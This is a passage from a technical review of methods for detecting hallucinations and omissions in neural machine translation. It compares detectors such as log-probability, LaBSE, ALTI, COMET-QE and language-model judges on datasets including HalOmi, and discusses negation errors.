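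Guerreiro and colleagues also built a procedure for repairing translations, DeHallucinator, which first flags translations by their log-probability. For each flagged translation, it generates ten alternatives with dropout switched on and selects the one that scores best on a second measure. They tested it on 200 flagged translations and had people label the results. When they used COMET-QE as the second measure, the share of correct translations rose from 33% to 85%, and hallucinations fell by about two thirds. Selecting by log-probability worked somewhat less well.

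A judge that cannot detect hallucinations can still choose replacements for them because the tasks differ. A detector has to compare translations of different sentences, some of which are much harder to translate than others. When a judge chooses a replacement, every candidate has the same source, and it only has to score a correct version above a wrong one. The candidates were also often good. The researchers conclude that most hallucinations come from bad luck in generation, since slightly disturbing the network is usually enough to produce a proper translation. In one example, a sentence about phones that "seem to be able to do everything except on laundry and dustproofing" replaced the stock sentence about friendly staff. The new sentence is clumsy but recognisably about the source.

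Fully detached hallucinations were the hardest to repair, and they seem to be more deeply rooted in the training data. The 118 cases contained only 44 different English sentences. Just 4 of these were exact copies of training sentences, but the others contained long stretches that occur often in the training data.

Dale and colleagues repeated the experiment with other ways of choosing between translations. Three people labelled new translations of 200 sentences, just over half of which had originally produced hallucinations. Choosing by COMET-QE cut the number of hallucinations by a factor of about 2.5 to 3, as did the two alternatives. COMET-QE was therefore still useful for this purpose, though LaBSE, a model that measures how similar two sentences are in meaning, left slightly fewer hallucinations.

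### Later detectors on the same translations

LaBSE was also the best detector. It turns the source and the translation into vectors and compares their directions, much as COMET compares sentence vectors, but its makers trained it to pick out a sentence's true translation from a set that also contained wrong ones, rather than to judge translation quality. Dale and colleagues found that it had an area of 0.92 for all hallucinations and almost doubled the precision of log-probability at 90% recall, from 13.9% to 25.9%. A model that judges whether one sentence implies another did nearly as well when the researchers required the source and the translation to imply each other.

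They also tested an internal detector called ALTI+, which traces each output token back through the network and estimates how much of it comes from the source and how much from the words the system has already written. A hallucinating system should draw mostly on its own words. For fully detached hallucinations, ALTI+ reached 67% precision at 90% recall, compared with 31% for log-probability, but across all hallucination types it was no better than log-probability.

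Guerreiro, Colombo and colleagues (2022), in *Optimal Transport for Unsupervised Hallucination Detection in Neural Machine Translation*, returned to attention with a more general method. They average the attention over the whole translation, which gives each source token a share *πⱼ*, and then ask how unusual these shares are. The first of their two measures compares them with a perfectly even distribution:

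½ Σ*ⱼ* |*πⱼ* − 1/*n*|.

With four source tokens and attention shares of 0.85, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.05, the first measure is 0.6, and with even shares it is 0. The second measure compares the shares with those from good translations of similar length. For each comparison, it calculates how much attention would have to move, and how far along the sentence, to turn one pattern into the other. It then averages the four smallest results. The combined detector uses the first measure for translations where that measure is extreme and the second for all others.

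The table gives the area under the ROC curve for each type of hallucination, as these researchers measured it.

| Detector | All types | Fully detached | Strongly detached | Oscillatory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence log-probability | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| Share of ignored source words | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| ALTI+ | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| Optimal transport (combined) | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
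| CometKiwi | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| LaBSE | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.85 |

The internal detectors are excellent at finding fully detached hallucinations, but most are poor at finding repetition. CometKiwi, the successor to COMET-QE, is best at finding repetition and worst at finding full detachment. COMET-QE shows the same pattern much more strongly. The optimal transport detector misses mild repetitions, such as "unmistakable in design and design", and translations that merely copy the German. It misses the copies because the system attends to each word in turn, as it should, when it produces them.

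All these results come from one small system and one pair of languages, and some of the detectors fail in other languages.

### A test with the opposite result

Xu and colleagues also built two collections of natural hallucinations, one from German legislation translated into English and one from English talks translated into Chinese. Both kinds of text were unfamiliar to the translation systems. The researchers mostly chose translations that scored low on automatic measures, and people labelled about 400 for each language pair. They found 189 hallucinations in the German–English collection and 111 in the English–Chinese one.

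Here the ranking of the two main detectors was reversed. The model's own probability had an area of 0.38 for German–English, which is worse than guessing, and 0.50 for English–Chinese. COMET-QE reached 0.82 and 0.89. The researchers read the translations and found that the system often gave low probability to faithful output with rare words and high probability to hallucinations made of common ones. The system was trained on other kinds of text, where many legal German words are rare, so low probability may simply have marked the difficult sentences.

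COMET-QE may have done well because of the kind of hallucination in these collections. One German sentence about the right to choose a profession was translated as a string of capitals beginning "THE PRIVACY OF ANY OTHER CLAIM, EXTRAINING STANDARDS", which is visibly broken English as well as unfaithful. A detector that only looked for excessive repetition found 59% of the German–English hallucinations and 71% of the English–Chinese ones. COMET-QE had also caught repetitive hallucinations in the earlier study, so the two studies' findings about the judge may be consistent and differ mainly because the hallucinations were of different kinds.

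The best detector overall was a tiny classifier that Xu and colleagues trained on provoked hallucinations, with areas under the curve of 0.91 and 0.97. It uses the contributions of the source tokens to each step of the translation. When a system hallucinates, these contributions hardly change from one word to the next, whereas in a normal translation they move through the sentence. The classifier's success on natural hallucinations supports provoking them, at least as training material.

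In the provoked hallucinations, however, the source's total contribution was slightly higher than in normal translations, while ALTI+ detects natural hallucinations because the source contributes little to them. The two studies measured contributions by different methods, which may explain some of the disagreement.

### Did the training data hold too few bad translations?

Guerreiro and colleagues suggest that COMET-QE failed because QE models are trained mostly on data with few bad translations. They take this explanation from two papers by a group at the Nara Institute of Science and Technology.

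In the first study, *Is this translation error critical?* (Sudoh, Takahashi and Nakamura, 2021), three annotators labeled 9,280 translations from the 2015 to 2017 translation competitions. Researchers often use the human scores from these competitions to train and test judges. On average, the annotators called 23% of the translations seriously misleading, 10% incomprehensible and 4% contradictory. They called only 0.5% unrelated to the reference, the label a fully detached hallucination would get. So training data like this would include many bad translations but hardly any of the kind that COMET-QE missed.

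Human raters had given unrelated translations the lowest scores of all, so the human scores were not at fault. A judge could have learned to penalise these translations if it had seen enough of them. With so few, ignoring them adds little to the squared error that training minimises, as the earlier example with 2 hallucinations in 1,000 showed.

In the second paper, *Multilingual Machine Translation Evaluation Metrics Fine-tuned on Pseudo-Negative Examples*, Takahashi, Ishibashi and colleagues (2021) tried to supply the missing examples. They made faulty sentences by replacing words in references with their opposites, and trained three judges to recognise them. Each judge had already learned from a different set of human scores. The average correlation with human ratings rose from 0.69 to 0.72 for one judge and from 0.71 to 0.72 for another, but fell from 0.70 to 0.51 for the third. These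 results are weak evidence about hallucinations in any case, because the judges had a reference and the faulty sentences differed from good ones by only a word or two.

Guerreiro, Colombo and colleagues compared COMET-QE with CometKiwi, whose training data included many hallucinations in some languages, on the German–English collection. For all hallucinations, the area under the ROC curve rose from 0.70 with COMET-QE to 0.87 with CometKiwi. They suggest that training on more bad examples may help. But CometKiwi, unlike COMET-QE, also encodes the source and the translation together, so the training data may not explain all of the improvement.

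Another measure, the false-alarm rate at 90% recall, improved only from 57% to 54%. However, the 54% figure is inconsistent with the paper's breakdown by type. According to the breakdown, CometKiwi could catch 90% of strongly detached hallucinations, the type it detects least well, with a false-alarm rate of 43%. The same threshold would catch at least 90% of the other two types, so the overall rate could not be higher than 43%. The improvement may therefore be larger than reported.

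LaBSE also supports the explanation. It was trained without human quality scores but with wrong translations throughout, and it detected fully detached hallucinations almost perfectly. In *Fact over Fiction*, Obeysekara and Jayatilleke (2026) report a similar result for translation from Sinhala, the main language of Sri Lanka. They trained a detector on a set in which half the translations were corrupted. It flagged 4.5% of correct translations, but all of those same translations when they were paired with the wrong source. A model can therefore learn to depend on the source if it is trained on enough bad examples.

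Training on made-up examples does not always carry over to real text. Xu and colleagues trained a large language encoder on about 300,000 examples, including sources paired with random translations. It reached an area under the curve of 0.93 on the English–Chinese talks but only 0.46 on the German legislation, which was less like its training text. On the whole, the evidence favours a narrower form of the explanation: QE models lacked examples of unrelated translations, and adding them helps if they resemble the texts the judge will be used on.

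### What rarity does to precision

Even a good detector raises mostly false alarms when hallucinations are rare. Earlier studies reported hallucination rates between 0.2% and 2% on familiar kinds of text, and Guerreiro and colleagues expected theirs to be near the lower end. If 0.2% of a million translations are hallucinations, a detector with 90% recall and a 2% false-alarm rate would catch 1,800 of them and raise about 20,000 false alarms.

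| | Number | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations | 2,000 | 1,800 |
| Other translations | 998,000 | 19,960 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 21,760 |

Only 1,800 of the 21,760 flags are correct, a precision of 8.3%. Catching every hallucination would raise precision only to 9.1%, while reducing the false-alarm rate to 0.2% would raise it to 47%. When errors are rare, precision depends far more on how often the detector flags good translations than on whether it catches the last few errors.

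Hallucinations made up 9% of the German–English collection and 45% of the legal one, so Xu and colleagues also ran a small trial under more realistic conditions, using 10,000 English news sentences translated into Chinese. They read the 20 translations that each of their three best detectors ranked as most suspicious, and 35% to 45% of these were hallucinations.

The study then set each detector to flag 1% of the translations and kept only those that both detectors in a pair flagged. One pair flagged 9 translations with a precision of 89%, and another flagged 12 with a precision of 83%. Combining detectors can therefore work very well, although adding COMET-QE to log-probability had failed. The two detectors have to catch the same hallucinations but make different mistakes on good translations. No one read the other translations, so it is unknown how many hallucinations the pairs missed.

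How much precision matters depends on what happens to the flagged translations. If a person has to read all 21,760, about 11 in 12 readings are wasted. If they are replaced automatically, a false alarm does little more than use some computing time, because almost all the translations that were correct before the repair in the German–English experiment stayed correct. Log-probability is therefore more practical for triggering a second attempt than for alerting human readers.

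### Log-probability and language models

The system in the German–English study had about 77 million parameters, which is tiny by present standards. Researchers have since asked whether confidence is still informative in stronger models. Obeysekara and Jayatilleke compared log-probability with their trained detector on corrupted Sinhala–English translations. Log-probability had an area under the curve of 0.88, and the trained detector had 0.97. In the best combination they found of these two and LaBSE, log-probability received a weight of zero.

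The researchers used a translation model to compute the probability of corrupted translations that people and programs had made, so this was not quite a test of a model's confidence in its own output. They also added up the log-probabilities without dividing by length, which penalizes long sentences.

The researchers then ran eight translation systems on 1,485 real sentences. For the strongest systems, log-probability and the trained detector were only weakly correlated, and the researchers concluded that these systems are confident about most of their remaining errors. Their counts do not support this. The trained detector flagged 51 translations by the smaller of the two strongest systems, and 28 of these were among the 30% in which that system had least confidence. For all eight systems the share was between 55% and 67%, when chance would give 30%. Low-confidence translations were therefore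 still more likely to be flagged, although a monitor that checked only the least confident 30% would have missed a third or more of what the detector flagged. Nobody labelled these translations by hand, so some of the flags are certainly wrong.

For general language models, the best recent evidence comes from Shapiro, Taneja and Goel (2026), in *HALT*. They argue that a single average loses useful information about where in the text a model was unsure. Their detector takes the 20 highest log-probabilities at every token and feeds the whole sequence to a small neural network. On a wide range of factual and logical errors, it matched or beat a detector about 30 times its size that reads the text itself. The method worked for eight model families, with models from 360 million to 70 billion parameters. So the probabilities of large models contain a signal, but it took a trained network to extract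 it. Also, most factual and logical errors are not detached from a source in the way a hallucinated translation is.

None of this work repeats the German–English experiment with a large language model as the translator. The plain average is still used, for instance as one of two confidence measures in *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection* (2025). Research on language models that translate also uses external detectors. *Mitigating Hallucinated Translations in Large Language Models with Hallucination-focused Preference Optimization* (2025) describes a method that finds hallucinations with BLASER 2.0-QE, a model that rates the similarity of source and translation from 1 to 5. The method then uses these hallucinations to train the translating model to avoid such output.

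An external detector is sometimes the only option, because a monitor can compute sequence log-probability only if it runs the model itself or the provider returns each token's probability with the text. It cannot do so when it receives only the text, such as a finished document from another organisation. Editing causes the same problem, because the probabilities apply to the words the model wrote, not to their replacements. The monitor could score the text with a second model, as the Sinhala study did, but that score could not show whether the first model had assigned its output a low probability.

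## Hallucinations and omissions in eighteen translation directions

The German–English results came from one small system trained for the experiment. *HalOmi* (Dale, Voita and colleagues, 2023) compared detectors on the output of a widely used system in eighteen translation directions. Translators labelled omissions as well as hallucinations. Some detectors that had done well on German–English failed here. COMET-QE, which had missed almost all the fully detached German–English hallucinations, was average at detecting hallucinations and poor at detecting omissions.

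The researchers tested NLLB-200, Meta's translation model for about 200 languages. Four months after its release, it was the third most used translation engine on Wikimedia's sites. They chose the smallest version, with 600 million parameters, because it was the most popular and probably the most likely to hallucinate. They paired English with five languages that have plenty of training data (Arabic, German, Mandarin Chinese, Russian and Spanish) and three that have little (Kashmiri, Manipuri and Yoruba). The ninth pair was Spanish and Yoruba. The model had been trained on each of these paired with English, but not on the two paired together. The researchers tested every pair in both directions, which made eighteen directions in total.

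### Finding errors in a good system

NLLB-200 rarely fails on clean text in major languages, so for thirteen of the eighteen directions the researchers added untidy comments, mostly from Wikipedia discussion pages, to the clean sentences from a standard test set. They scored the translations with eight measures, including COMET-QE, sequence log-probability and LaBSE, and used the scores to choose which translations people would label. For English into Arabic, they picked 40 translations at random, 59 by a random draw weighted towards suspicious ones, and 45 from the worst-scoring. The final dataset has 144 to 197 translations per direction.

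Because of the random share, HalOmi also contains ordinary sound translations, which the German–English collection lacked.

Two other choices removed errors that a reader can spot without the source. The researchers prevented the system from repeating any sequence of four tokens, which rules out most oscillatory hallucinations, and they discarded translations that the annotators found incomprehensible. COMET-QE had been good at catching repetition in the German–English study, but these translations contained little repetition for it to catch.

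### Hallucination or mistranslation

One professional translator labelled each translation and a second reviewed the labels. Both first had to pass a test with a score of 96%.

Annotators had to decide whether a wrong word was a hallucination or only a bad attempt at translating something. The guidelines gave them three questions about the wrong word and any source word it might have come from. Do the two words belong to the same broad category of meaning? Is there a semantic connection between them? Can you think of a reasonable explanation for how one led to the other? The wrong word was a hallucination only if the answer to all three was no.

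Severity depended on how many words the error affected. A word-level hallucination or omission affects one or two words, a partial one at least three, and a full one all except perhaps one or two.

This scale grades errors by how much text they affect, not by how much harm they could do. A medicine label that lost the word "not" in translation would have only a word-level omission, the mildest grade. It would count the same as a real example in which the Spanish translation of "Most televisions are made in a way to please the general public" left out "in a way". Replacing a word with its opposite, such as "sold" with "bought", would not count at all, because the words are related, which makes the error a mistranslation.

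Some of the labelled errors are hardly errors. A Spanish translation called Newt Gingrich the former president of the "Cámara de Representantes", where the English had only "Speaker of the House". A translator marked "de Representantes" as hallucinated because no English word corresponds to it, but the phrase is correct and a Spanish reader might need it. Under HalOmi's labels, a detector that passes this sentence has missed a hallucination. Dale and colleagues acknowledge that they graded errors by number of words rather than by damage to the meaning.

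In every direction, at least 3% of the labelled translations contained a hallucination and at least 17% an omission. These shares are a poor guide to how common such errors are in everyday use, because the researchers sought out translations with errors. They classed translations with both errors as hallucinations, and tested omission detection only on translations without hallucinations. Most full omissions were also full hallucinations, so the omission test consists largely of milder cases, which probably accounts for some of its difficulty.

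### Scoring detectors on graded errors

The area under the ROC curve works for two classes, faulty and sound, but HalOmi has four grades. The researchers took every pair of translations with different labels, calculated the share that the detector ranked wrongly, and subtracted it from 1. With two classes, this equals the area under the curve, and guessing still scores about 0.5.

Suppose a detector gives four translations these suspicion scores:

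| Translation | Label | Suspicion |
|---|---|---|
| A | No hallucination | 0.1 |
| B | No hallucination | 0.5 |
| C | Partial | 0.4 |
| D | Full | 0.9 |

A and B have the same label, which leaves five pairs to check. The detector ranks four of them correctly and reverses B and C, so it scores 1 − 1/5 = 0.8. If it had given D only 0.3, it would also have ranked D below both B and C and scored 0.4.

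Every pair has equal weight, so ranking a perfect translation as worse than a full hallucination lowers the overall score no more than confusing a two-word hallucination with a three-word one. The score can therefore hide a failure on the worst errors if those errors are a small part of the collection.

### Tracing words back to the source

ALTI, the internal detector that estimates how much of each output token comes from the source, was designed to explain a network's predictions. Let *cᵢⱼ* be the share of output token *i* that ALTI attributes to source token *j*. For an output of *m* tokens, the score is

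(1/*m*) Σ*ᵢ* Σ*ⱼ* *cᵢⱼ*,

which is the average share of an output token that comes from the source. A low value suggests a hallucination.

An omission need not lower this score, because the words that the system did write may all come from the source. Dale and colleagues therefore reversed the calculation and asked how much the system used each of the *n* source tokens on average:

(1/*n*) Σ*ᵢ* Σ*ⱼ* *cᵢⱼ*.

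In one example, the source had two sentences about a tomb discovered in 1922, and the Spanish translation left out the second. ALTI scored this translation 0.56, not far below the 0.64 for a correct translation elsewhere in the paper. The reversed scores differed more, at 0.29 for the incomplete translation and 0.56 for the correct one.

The two formulas divide the same sum by different quantities, so reversed ALTI equals ALTI multiplied by *m*/*n*, the length of the output relative to the source. It is very sensitive to a translation that stops early and much less sensitive to a missing word. The translation that lost "in a way" scored 0.61 on reversed ALTI, higher than the correct translation.

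### A quality estimation model built on sentence similarity

The external detectors included the sentence encoders LaBSE and LASER, a model that checks whether the source and the translation imply each other, and BLASER 2.0-QE, a QE model like COMET-QE. For BLASER 2.0-QE, an encoder called SONAR, trained on a very large number of languages, produces one vector for the source and one for the translation, and a small network turns them into a score. *OTTAWA* (Huang, Ghaddar and colleagues, 2024) reports that BLASER 2.0-QE was trained on about 123,400 translations in 62 language pairs, which people had rated for similarity of meaning. COMET-QE was trained on general quality scores, which also reflect fluency.

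The table gives average scores for the ten high-resource directions and the six that pair English with a low-resource language, as listed by Huang and colleagues.

| Detector | Hallucinations, high-resource | Hallucinations, low-resource | Omissions, high-resource | Omissions, low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence log-probability | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| ALTI | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.46 | 0.49 |
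| Reversed ALTI | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| Optimal transport (attention) | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| LaBSE | 0.89 | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| BLASER 2.0-QE | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.67 |

Log-probability is excellent at finding hallucinations in major languages but little better than chance at finding omissions. The score averages over only the words the system wrote, so a translation that lacks half the source can still score well if the system assigns a high probability to each word it includes.

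Most external detectors got much worse in low-resource languages, presumably because their training data contained too little text in those languages. The entailment model, which had nearly matched LaBSE on German–English, fell from 0.79 in high-resource directions to 0.52 in low-resource ones with both kinds of error scored together. BLASER 2.0-QE was the exception for hallucinations, which shows that a QE model can detect them. Its successor, BLASER 3 (*Omnilingual MT*, 2026), accepts source text in more than 1,600 languages.

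The training method in *Mitigating Hallucinated Translations in Large Language Models with Hallucination-focused Preference Optimization* reduced hallucinations by 96%, as measured by BLASER 2.0-QE, the same detector that had chosen the training examples. To check that this result was not circular, the researchers also measured the rate with a rule that counts repeated phrases, and it fell from 0.81% to 0.06%. This confirms that the model repeated itself less, but the rule cannot detect a fluent sentence about the wrong subject.

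### COMET-QE on HalOmi

COMET-QE averaged 0.75 for hallucinations across all eighteen directions, which put it in the middle of the methods compared. Log-probability scored 0.79, LaBSE 0.78, LASER 0.75 and ALTI 0.74. For omissions, COMET-QE scored 0.59, against 0.77 for reversed ALTI. With both kinds of error scored together, it reached 0.71 in high-resource directions and 0.63 in low-resource ones. For translation between Spanish and Yoruba, it barely beat guessing.

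*Enhanced Hallucination Detection in Neural Machine Translation through Simple Detector Aggregation* (Himmi, Staerman and colleagues, 2024) found a similar improvement over the German–English result. COMET-QE's area under the curve for hallucinations was 0.70 on the German–English collection and 0.82 on HalOmi's ten high-resource directions. However, the HalOmi test used over 3,000 translations, and HalOmi has only about 1,500 natural ones in those directions. The others probably came from a set that Dale's team had made by deliberately weakening the system.

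COMET-QE's score rose on HalOmi, while LaBSE's fell from 0.92 to 0.89. If HalOmi's ordinary sound translations had made the task easier, every detector should have benefited. The difference may come from the hallucinations themselves, since HalOmi counts even a single added word, while the German–English collection contains only serious detachment and repetition. Neither paper reports how COMET-QE did on full hallucinations alone, so it could still be missing many of them despite its average of 0.75.

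Himmi and colleagues also resolve an inconsistency in the earlier comparison of COMET-QE with CometKiwi on German–English. They report CometKiwi's false-alarm rate at 90% recall as 35% instead of 54%, considerably lower than COMET-QE's 57%.

The main aim was to combine detectors. Because detectors use different scales, the method rescales each one's scores using its lowest and highest scores on a sample of translations, then adds them up. On German–English this raised the area from 0.92 for LaBSE alone to 0.94, and cut the false-alarm rate at 90% recall from 27% to 17%. On HalOmi the area rose from 0.89 to 0.91. Two well-chosen detectors gave much of the benefit. Taking the most alarming score from any detector worked worse than LaBSE alone, probably because one unreliable detector can then override the rest.

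### Why the attention detector failed

The optimal transport detector, which flags unusual patterns of attention, had reached 0.87 on the German–English hallucinations but averaged 0.53 on HalOmi. Dale and colleagues first checked their implementation and came within two points of the published German–English results, so a programming error is unlikely to explain the drop.

They found that NLLB-200 typically directs about 75% of its attention to the marker that ends the source sentence, so almost every translation, good or bad, has a very uneven attention pattern. Leaving out the marker raised the score of one version of the detector from 0.49 to 0.55 and slightly lowered the scores of others.

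They attribute such reversals to earlier studies' reliance on a single language pair. That is not quite right for this detector, because Guerreiro and colleagues had also tested it on Nepali–English and Romanian–English systems and found the same trends as for German–English. The behavior of the particular translation system may matter more than the language, and a team that wants to use attention would have to test the detector again on its own system.

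The same detector did work for omissions, with an average score of 0.71, because a system that skips part of the source also places little attention on that part.

### Hallucinations from a weakened system

Dale and colleagues also tested whether provoking hallucinations changes which detector looks best. They weakened the parts of NLLB-200 that read the source, multiplying the output of those layers by 0.3, and had people label the resulting translations under the same guidelines.

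| Detector | Natural hallucinations | Artificial hallucinations |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence log-probability | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| LaBSE | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| COMET-QE | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| ALTI | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| Entailment | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Optimal transport (attention) | 0.53 | 0.61 |

Someone who tested only on artificial errors would choose ALTI and rank log-probability well below it, but log-probability does better than ALTI on natural errors. For omissions, reversed ALTI scored 0.77 on natural errors but only 0.62 on artificial ones, where the entailment model overtook it.

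ALTI has an advantage on artificial hallucinations because the researchers caused them by cutting the system's use of the source, which is what ALTI measures. Natural hallucinations can have other causes. The two sets also contained different mixtures of errors, so the researchers repeated the comparison on smaller sets with equal numbers of each type from each direction. ALTI still scored higher on the artificial set, by 0.83 to 0.76, and lower on the natural one, by 0.77 to 0.81.

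This is compatible with the success of Xu and colleagues' classifier, because provoked errors can help train a detector even when testing on them is a misleading way to choose between detectors.

### Aligning words to find what is missing

A single suspicion score does not show whether a translation has added something or left something out. To tell the two apart, Huang and colleagues matched words in the source with words in the output. The system may have invented an output word that has no counterpart in the source, or omitted a source word that has no counterpart in the output.

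Ordinary alignment programs are bad at detecting hallucinations and omissions because their designers assumed that the translation is correct. If "cat" in the source has no good match in the output, such a program will usually match it with an unrelated word. OTTAWA, the aligner that Huang and colleagues built, adds an empty word to one side, at the same distance from every real word. This is normally the median distance between source and output words. Any number of words with only poor matches can then align with the empty word instead. The program aligns the texts in both directions and keeps only the matches found in both.

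With word vectors from LaBSE, OTTAWA averaged 0.79 for both hallucinations and omissions over the eighteen directions. BLASER 2.0-QE scored 0.83 for hallucinations and 0.74 for omissions. When the researchers replaced OTTAWA's aligner with SimAlign, a standard one, the hallucination score fell to 0.51. OTTAWA was weaker at detecting hallucinations in low-resource languages, where it averaged 0.67, because it depends on how well LaBSE represents those languages. In the major languages, OTTAWA's two scores mostly separated hallucinations from omissions, while LaBSE's own similarity scores could not.

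The empty word brought no such gain for omissions, where an older aligner that uses ordinary optimal transport also reached 0.79. Huang and colleagues explain that many omissions in HalOmi are translations that stop too early, and the words that are present still align normally. Such cases also suit reversed ALTI, which depends on the translation's length. High omission scores on HalOmi are therefore stronger evidence that a method can detect truncated translations than that it can detect a condition or date missing from the middle of an otherwise complete one.

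OTTAWA has more trouble identifying the exact words. Across all directions it scored 0.70 for hallucinated words and 0.71 for omitted ones, while ALTI scored 0.78 for both. Dale and colleagues also tried a contrastive form of log-probability, which subtracts the log-probability the system would give the same word if the source were empty. A word that is just as likely without the source probably came from the system's knowledge of the language. In high-resource directions, the contrastive form found hallucinated words better than plain log-probability. Combining log-probability with ALTI worked better than either alone, partly because log-probability tends to mark the beginnings of sentences and ALTI the endings.

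### Language models as hallucination detectors

General language models can judge translations without special training. In *Machine Translation Hallucination Detection for Low and High Resource Languages*, Benkirane, Gongas and colleagues (2024) asked eight of these models whether each natural translation in HalOmi contained a hallucination. They used the German–English pair to choose the instructions and tested the models on the other sixteen directions.

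They merged the three grades of hallucination into one and measured performance by the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), a correlation between verdicts and labels that runs from −1 to 1, where guessing gives about 0. The MCC suits HalOmi because the classes are uneven. Of the 148 English–Russian translations, 141 have no hallucination, so a judge that always answered "no" would be right 95% of the time but score 0 on the MCC.

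In the high-resource directions, Llama3-70B reached 0.63 and BLASER 2.0-QE 0.46. In low-resource directions the advantage largely disappeared. Claude Sonnet was the best language model there and did about as well as BLASER 2.0-QE, which missed more hallucinations but raised fewer false alarms. Between Spanish and Yoruba, Claude Opus scored 0.28 and BLASER 2.0-QE 0.11, and many methods performed close to chance from Yoruba into Spanish.

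Part of the gap in major languages may come from how the researchers turned scores into verdicts. A language model outputs yes or no, but a similarity score needs a threshold, which the researchers set using only German–English. BLASER 2.0-QE looked much stronger on HalOmi's ranking score, which does not depend on a threshold. The language models may also have been trained on HalOmi, as it had been public since 2023.

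The English–Russian scores are also based on only seven hallucinations. Log-probability scored 0.95 and ALTI 0.36, but a few different sentences could change either figure considerably. Averages over many directions are more reliable than the result for any one of them.

### Partial omissions and newer QE models

In *M2PO*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) also used HalOmi to test CometKiwi-XXL and XCOMET-XXL, two large successors of the models in the earlier studies. They wanted to train translation systems on such judges' scores, and a system trained that way can learn to exploit whatever the judge misses. They argue that QE models systematically miss partial errors.

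To show this, they calculated the correlation between each judge's scores and the human omission labels, first without partial omissions and then with them. The table gives the correlations multiplied by 100.

| Judge | Without partial omissions | With partial omissions | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| CometKiwi-XXL | 65.9 | 54.3 | 11.6 |
| XCOMET-XXL | 73.1 | 62.4 | 10.7 |
| WSPAlign, a word aligner | 72.6 | 63.7 | 8.9 |
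| Gemini 2.0 Flash, estimating how much of the source survives | 79.7 | 71.7 | 8.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini, sorting translations into four grades | 78.5 | 71.2 | 7.3 |

Every judge loses at least 7 points, and the QE models lose the most. Perfect translations and completely missing ones are easy to tell apart, so adding the cases in between lowers almost any correlation. Only about 3 or 4 points of the QE models' loss are specific to them. The losses are much smaller for partial hallucinations, at 3.5 points for CometKiwi-XXL and 2.9 for XCOMET-XXL.

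The average scores also show that CometKiwi-XXL penalizes omissions, including partial ones. It gave translations without omissions 64 on average, those with partial omissions 36 and those with full omissions 9. Its drop for partial omissions was larger than that of Gemini, whose averages were 81, 61 and 9. But the scores for individual translations vary so much that some incomplete ones still get high marks.

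One German sentence in the paper is a request to recycle only completely emptied containers. CometKiwi-XXL gave 69 to a translation that left out both "only" and "completely", 45 to one that left out just "completely", and 77 to the full translation. It therefore scored the best translation highest, but the worst one above the middle one. XCOMET-XXL ranked all three correctly, but its scores, from 86 to 90, were too close together for a threshold to be of much use.

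Wang and colleagues addressed this by multiplying CometKiwi-XXL's score by a factor between 0.1 and 1, based on GPT-4o-mini's grade for faithfulness. A fluent but incomplete translation then loses most of its reward. After the system was trained with this reward and several other changes, people judged 89% of a sample of its translations fully faithful, up from 73%. Gemini's estimate of how much of the source was preserved was 97.9% for the full method and 97.0% without the faithfulness factor, so the factor helped but was not the only cause of the improvement.

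They also found that the average log-probability from a newer translation model rose steadily with the share of the source that Gemini judged had survived, which they took as a sign that a model's confidence can compensate for the judge's weaknesses. HalOmi's own results are less encouraging for omissions, where log-probability scored an average of 0.56. Translations that preserve little of the source are often hallucinations as well, so log-probability could follow this trend without being sensitive to omissions. The newer model was also scoring NLLB-200's translations, so the probabilities did not measure its confidence in its own.

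### Newer and larger collections

All the natural translations in HalOmi come from one model that is now several years old. *Challenging Multilingual LLMs* (2025) collects 5,435 hallucinations by four language models translating from English into eleven languages. Language-model judges picked out the candidates, and experts confirmed them. The judges agreed with human labels in at least 94% of cases. However, the collection cannot show how many hallucinations such judges miss, because the experts never saw any that all the judges missed.

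Omissions in recent output are often a tiny part of the text. *Scaling Unsupervised Word Alignment to Documents via Structural Constraints* (2026) applies word alignment to whole documents from the 2024 translation competition, in which people had marked omissions and additions. The omissions covered 0.2% of the characters in one set and 1.1% in another. Omissions this small give little signal to a detector that relies on unusually short output.

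*HAT* (Chatterjee, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents the largest collection so far, with 350,959 translations in 38 language pairs. Professional translators marked the hallucinated words in each translation. Each pair has 8,000 to 10,000 translations, roughly fifty times as many as HalOmi has per direction, which is enough to compare detectors within a single pair.

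## Negation flips and other small errors with serious consequences

HalOmi grades errors by how many words they affect, so a missing "not" falls into its mildest class. The signals used to detect hallucinations also help little, because a translation that has lost its "not" is still about the right subject, has almost the right length and draws nearly all its words from the source. Researchers have therefore built separate tests for negation flips and for wrong names and numbers. Judges from 2020 and 2021 did badly on many of these tests. Newer judges catch most of the errors but often raise many false alarms.

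### Why a reversal barely changes a similarity score

Take the German warning *Sie dürfen dieses Medikament nicht mit Alkohol einnehmen*, "You must not take this medicine with alcohol." Both sentences have eight words, and each German word has one English counterpart. Imagine a very simple judge that gives counterparts the same vector and gives unrelated words vectors at right angles to each other, all of length 1. The judge averages the vectors in each sentence and takes the cosine of the angle between the two averages, which is 1 when they point the same way. If the sentences have *m* and *n* different words and share *k* of them, the cosine is

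*k* / √(*mn*).

| English translation | Words shared with the German | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| You must not take this medicine with alcohol | 8 of 8 | 1.00 |
| You must take this medicine with alcohol | 7 of 7 | 0.94 |
| You should never drink alcohol while on this medicine | 4 of 9 | 0.47 |

Reversing the warning lowers its similarity score by 6%, while translating it correctly but more freely lowers the score by more than half, so any threshold that rejects the reversed warning also rejects the correct translation.

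Real encoders do better than this because they adjust each word's vector to its context, so a "not" also changes the vector for "take", and they place "never" close to "not". COMET also uses more than a single cosine. Its regression layer receives the difference between the sentence vectors in every dimension, so it could learn that a difference in negation matters more than a difference in style. But it learns this only if the training scores are lower for reversals than for harmless slips, and scores based on editing effort don't make that distinction.

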